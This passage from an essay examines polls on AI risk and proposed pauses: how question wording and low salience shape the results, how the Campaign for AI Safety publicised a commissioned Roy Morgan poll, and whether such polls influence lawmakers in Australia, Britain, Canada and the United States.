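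Pollsters also still use one-sided introductions. Verasight told 1,509 Americans that "some experts" had proposed a pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour and 16% opposed. YouGov's experiment suggests that the mention of experts contributed little to this result. The lack of any alternative may have contributed more.

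Some changes of wording don't change people's answers. In 2018, GovAI randomly varied whether it asked Americans about "AI", "robots" or both, and their answers about the need for careful management stayed the same. A pollster could test which features of a pause do matter with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this method to study AI rules for workplaces, policing and warfare. A similar study could separately vary a pause's length, its legal force and the alternative to it, which the 2023 polls did not do.

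### Whether people had thought about it before

Wording has more influence on people who have not made up their minds. Elsey and Moss worried that some of their respondents gave "pseudo-opinions", answers invented on the spot about an unfamiliar subject. One way to judge this is by salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they are not prompted about it.

By that measure, AI was a minor worry in 2023. When Elsey and Moss asked which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Even the 4% figure overstates salience, because AI was on the list they showed people. YouGov found concern about extinction that month, but most people in the Rethink Priorities poll worried little about AI in their daily lives.

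In mid-2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of human extinction without giving them a list. Nine percent mentioned AI, 58% climate change, and 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI. The gap is more striking because most people in the Rethink Priorities survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. That should have made the figures higher without a list, as it did for climate change, which only 38% chose in YouGov's poll.

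Rethink Priorities suggested two explanations. AI may not occur to people until somebody mentions it, or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. A little evidence supports the second. Elsey and Moss had asked Americans to guess what share of others thought extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. But the gap may only mean that people overestimate how worried others are.

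Low salience also limits the political significance of concern about extinction. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue in 2023, and the AI Policy Institute acknowledged that year that AI was less salient than other topics. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still ranked at least two other issues higher. The headline attributes this to indifference, but some of these voters may instead doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk.

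## How do advocates use commissioned polls, and does it work?

### From questionnaire to demand

A press release made the Campaign's Australian poll public on 29 August 2023. It quoted Roy Morgan's chief executive, Michele Levine, and Nik Samoylov, and gave contact details for both. Roy Morgan said it conducted the survey "in conjunction with" the Campaign. The Campaign told its supporters more plainly that it had commissioned the poll.

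Samoylov first said the poll had found that most Australians were pessimistic about AI, then said it "suggests that people want government regulation". Finally, straight after the extinction figure, Samoylov said the government had no time to delay regulation or a ban on developing "dangerous AI that can be misused or cause grave accidents".

No closed question covered regulation or a ban. Regulation came up only when people explained their views in their own words. Roy Morgan ranked it second among the sceptics' reasons, and four of the nine sceptics it quoted mentioned regulation or the law, but it published no percentage. The poll therefore shows that some people were thinking about regulation, but not how many wanted it. None of the 19 respondents Roy Morgan quoted asked for a ban. Samoylov didn't strictly claim that the public wanted one, but a reader could easily get that impression,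 and might forget that 80% had said no to the extinction question.

Levine went nearly as far, saying that Australians felt "a clear need for regulation" and that one in five were "so concerned" about AI that they saw a real risk of extinction. The question was about what people believed, not how concerned they were. This matters more coming from the pollster, because an advocate who hires an established company is partly paying for its reputation for neutrality. Samoylov and Levine were probably right that Australians wanted regulation, which is popular in most polls on the subject, but a question about it would have settled the matter.

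### What the press printed

At least five outlets, mostly trade or specialist publications, wrote about the poll, and Sky News mentioned it. Articles in the advertising magazine B&T, the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, and Startup Daily (2023), which covers new technology companies, each changed the meaning of at least one result. So did Women's Agenda's *Women are more sceptical of AI than men, new research finds*, which led with the difference between the sexes.

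| Outlet | What Roy Morgan found | What the outlet wrote |
|---|---|---|
| B&T | 20% believe AI presents a risk of extinction within two decades | 20% "Think It'll Lead To Human Extinction!" |
| Startup Daily | The same | 20% "believe it will end humanity" within 20 years |
| Information Age | 51% of people under 35 think AI creates more problems than it solves | 51% of them "think AI is as good as the hype" |
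| Women's Agenda | 57% think AI creates more problems than it solves | 57% think it "will create" more problems |

B&T and Startup Daily made their errors in a headline and a summary, the parts most people read, and both reported the extinction result correctly further down. B&T then advertised a different article with a joke about the 20% who "thought AI would destroy the world". Information Age's reversal of the result for younger people looks like a slip. The change of tense in Women's Agenda is a smaller error, but it changes the meaning, because somebody could think that AI causes more trouble than it is worth today and expect it to improve.

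All four outlets also printed Samoylov's call for a ban, and none pointed out that the poll hadn't asked about one. Information Age did not mention the Campaign's part in the survey, so Samoylov came across as an outside commentator. It also left the quotation marks off Samoylov's sentence about people wanting regulation, as if it were a finding. Women's Agenda wrote that Levine wanted regulation "particularly to protect the jobs of Australians", which goes beyond what the release quoted Levine as saying. Startup Daily was the most candid about the sponsor, calling the Campaign a "lobby group" and naming Samoylov as Conjointly's founder. Only Information Age gave an opposing view, from an industry association whose members include Apple, Meta and Google.

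The poll worked as publicity. It got a tiny group's most radical demand into four publications, three of which named the group as a partner in the research. Whether the poll was good value is unclear, because neither the Campaign nor Roy Morgan published the price, and the Campaign did not explain how it had paid for a national survey weeks after its bank account was nearly empty.

### What the Campaign told governments

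The poll came too late for the Australian government's consultation on AI, which closed on 4 August, five days before Roy Morgan began fieldwork. The Parliament of South Australia's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) took submissions until 18 August, when the fieldwork was complete but the results were not yet published. The Campaign made submissions to that inquiry and to a Canadian consultation, but it is unclear whether either submission cited a poll.

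The Campaign for AI Safety's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in NSW* (2023), a submission the New South Wales parliament received on 19 October, asked for a ban on developing general-purpose AI more powerful than GPT-4. To enforce the ban, the state would monitor data centres' electricity use and require cloud computing companies to identify their customers. The Campaign also wanted the state government to stop using any model whose training took more than 10²³ computing operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020.

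The Campaign did not base any of these proposals on the poll. It cited the poll once, in a chapter on jobs, to show that 57% of Australians thought AI creates more problems than it solves, mostly because of job losses and misuse. It left out the need for regulation, which Roy Morgan had ranked between those two reasons, and the 20% who saw a risk of extinction. It supported the ban with warnings from AI scientists and company leaders. The Campaign used the poll more carefully here than Samoylov did in the press release, though it is odd that a group asking for regulation left out the one sign that the public wanted it. The submission opened by granting that AI "has improved people's lives overall", which fits better with the 43% than with the 57%.

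There is little sign that the poll impressed legislators. When the South Australian committee reported in November, Brown, the member who had proposed the inquiry, told the state parliament that many Australians viewed AI with "a great deal of trepidation". Brown mentioned job losses, deepfakes and privacy, but named no poll. Job losses were the top reason in Roy Morgan's survey, but all three concerns were common in the news by 2023 and need not have come from a poll. Brown also recalled the early Victorians who thought that train travel caused madness, and shortly afterwards mentioned people who think AI will end human life.

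The committee had received 46 submissions and heard 21 witnesses. Its 15 recommendations included privacy reforms but leaned towards adopting AI, with more investment, more teaching about AI and a plan to market the state to AI companies. ATSE's *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence in South Australia* (2023), from the national academy for technology and engineering, had given the committee more optimistic polling, in which 69% of Australians expected AI to have a net positive impact on the country. Both this figure and Roy Morgan's can be true, since ATSE's concerns the future and Roy Morgan's the present, and a politician who sees both can quote whichever is more convenient.

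Expert warnings seem to have had more influence. Jeremy Buckingham, the politician who chaired the New South Wales inquiry, linked it in *AI inquiry announced* to a statement in which AI company leaders and others had warned of extinction. He wrote this weeks before Roy Morgan's survey. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What We Heard*, the official summary of the Canadian consultation, likewise begins with calls for action from experts. That consultation led to a voluntary code, far short of a moratorium. iNFOnews' *Ottawa rolls out voluntary code of conduct for AI* reported that a dozen companies and organisations initially signed it, including BlackBerry and Telus. Even the Campaign for AI Safety credited experts with what it considered a major success, British prime minister Rishi Sunak's 2023 promise to look into existential risk. It congratulated Krueger, an academic,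 and the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the leaders' statement.

### Polls that name the policy

Larger groups have since asked directly about the policies they want, as Control AI had already done in its 2023 British poll. Control AI hired YouGov again to survey 2,344 British adults, and BGR's *Brits want to ban ‘smarter-than-human’ AI* (2025) reported the results that February. In the survey, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, 75% wanted a ban on AI that can escape its environment, and only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation. Support for banning smarter-than-human AI was 60%, the same as for an international treaty to ban it in the 2023 poll. The questions may differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figure had not visibly risen after sixteen months of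 campaigning and rapid AI progress.

Control AI also had support from politicians, which Samoylov had lacked. Alongside the poll, 16 lawmakers from both main parties issued a statement urging the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Labour had made that promise before the 2024 election, but in office the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had come to stress AI's value for economic growth. Not all coverage was sympathetic. BGR's writer wanted safe AI but added "good luck with that" to the headline and called a ban futile because other countries would carry on.

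In the United States, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 73% favoured strong regulation and 12% opposed it, while 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The institute called the results "a clear mandate" for caution.

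"Mandate" is too strong a word. The institute gave respondents brief descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI, which made them more likely to understand the questions. But unlike most voters, they had just had the subject explained to them. Headline figures can also combine quite different opinions. The 57% who objected to developing expert-level AI under current conditions consisted of 17% who never wanted it and 40% who would accept it once it was safe and controllable. The second group might be content with strict testing.

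When the institute gave people a list of reasons not to develop advanced AI, they rated those about extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power highest. Roy Morgan had earlier asked without a list, and people mentioned jobs most often.

The AI Policy Institute took more care over alternatives in its June 2026 survey, in which voters much preferred mandatory standards to a ban. They also preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Federal politicians were debating these choices, and the institute published its full question wording and detailed results. The wording still favored the institute's side a little, because it described the dangers the standards would prevent, such as AI that helps make biological weapons. The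 stated margin of error, ±4.2 points, is fairly wide but too small to overturn a 70-point lead.

Advocates can use a poll like this to choose a demand as well as to promote one. Given the institute's results, someone who wants to slow AI would be wise to ask for mandatory testing before asking for a moratorium.

### A poll without a campaign behind it

The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, runs an annual poll that no AI campaign commissioned. Comparing it with advocates' polls is one way to check whether those polls create the worry they report. Lyons-Jones, who oversees the Lowy poll, reported in 2026 that 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up 12 points from 2024, while 34% thought the opposite.

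Roy Morgan's figure for sceptics in October 2025 was almost the same, at 65%. The two questions aren't identical, and the agreement could be partly luck. In 2024, Lowy's figure was 52%, lower than the 57% in the Campaign's poll a year earlier. Still, both organisations found a sceptical majority that grew substantially, so the Campaign's sponsorship probably didn't create the majority it publicised. Lowy's result doesn't support the rest of Samoylov's quotation, because Lowy asked about risks and benefits, not regulation or bans.

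### Whether laws follow opinion

In *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that public support often comes years before politicians act, and gave marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. It acknowledged that Congress had not yet acted on voters' wishes about AI, but urged advocates to persevere.

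The examples are poorly chosen. Congress has enacted neither term limits for its members nor universal health insurance, despite decades of favourable polls. Better examples would still prove little by themselves, because a fair test would also have to count the popular policies that never became law. The centre has a good reply, which is that activists must turn opinion into pressure, and that this takes time. But then much of the effect comes from the pressure, and a poll is at most a first step.

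Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they draw on political science research to argue that when an issue has low salience, public support matters little, and elites and institutions decide the outcome. They say this favours the technology lobby in the United States. On this view, another poll showing 70% support for regulation changes nothing if hardly anyone votes on the issue.

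Samoylov's own petition illustrates the problem. The Campaign for AI Safety described it as "gaining momentum" in June 2023, when it had 53 signatures, and it closed the next month with 69. In August, 20% of Roy Morgan's respondents said AI presents a risk of human extinction, which would be about four million Australians. Many of them had surely never heard of the petition. But as politicians know, answering a poll by text message is also much easier than finding and signing a petition.

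### The Seismic Foundation's test

If salience is the obstacle, advocates need to know which messages would raise it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents saw each message about three times on average.

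This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, which also removes most of the effect of acquiescence bias. Jobs came first and children second, and the messages about children performed most consistently. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

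The results only rank the messages, so they don't show how many people each would persuade. A message could rank first and persuade few people, or rank last and still persuade some. The theme of existential risk also had only three messages, which is few for such a broad subject. In the mental health theme, a single message about an AI therapist lowered the average score. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the theme's other messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

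Jobs was the winning theme, but people in focus groups seldom connected the threat to jobs with politics. They cared a great deal about jobs, but often considered it their own responsibility to retrain. This makes children, the second-place theme, more promising for a campaign.

All four authors work in or near advocacy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they would not have guessed the poor score for extinction from their own experience. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, and they describe the test as validating an argument they had already made.

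That strategy depends on a further step they did not test. They hope anger about harms such as chatbot-related suicides will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Advocates of a moratorium have even more reason to worry, because parents who want safer chatbots may not object to more powerful ones.

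### Evidence from legislators

The most promising American case concerns a different kind of moratorium, a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reported on 25 June that 55% of voters opposed it and 18% supported it. Even Trump voters opposed it, by 44% to 23%. Six days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. The poll was well timed and came from a conservative group that Republicans might listen to. But many state officials of both parties were also fighting the proposal, and 27% of voters were unsure. The poll may have reassured senators who already opposed the proposal, but it is unlikely to have produced a nearly unanimous vote.

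Advocates keep supplying such figures. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the American consumer group Public Citizen, combines results from many pollsters into a single case for regulation. In one result, 81% of likely voters agree that Congress should not stop states from enforcing their own laws on children's online safety and privacy. A collection like this is harder to dismiss than one sponsor's poll, but it still has any faults the polls share, such as questions that offer no alternative.

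Governments value polling on AI enough to pay for their own. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned Deltapoll to survey people in nine countries, and reported widespread support for safety testing, which the government already favoured. A minister who has such a survey has little need for an advocate's, and may use either to justify a decision already made.

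In Australia, the closest thing to a success is the national AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025. PauseAI's Australian branch lists the announcement as achieving one of its three main goals, with an international treaty and mandatory guardrails still to come. Polling played some part in the lobbying. *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI*, from the Australian policy organisation Good Ancestors, describes how the group urged senators to support such an institute, and lists a representative survey of Australians' views on AI risk among its resources. But Australia had already committed, at an international summit in Seoul, to creating an institute, as *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* pointed out in 2025. That campaign used an open letter from experts and a scorecard of election candidates to press politicians to keep the commitment. Nobody can tell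 how much the survey contributed alongside these other pressures.

Advocates could test more directly whether commissioned polls work by sending local poll results to a randomly chosen half of a parliament's members, then comparing how the two halves speak and vote. None of these groups appears to have tried this.
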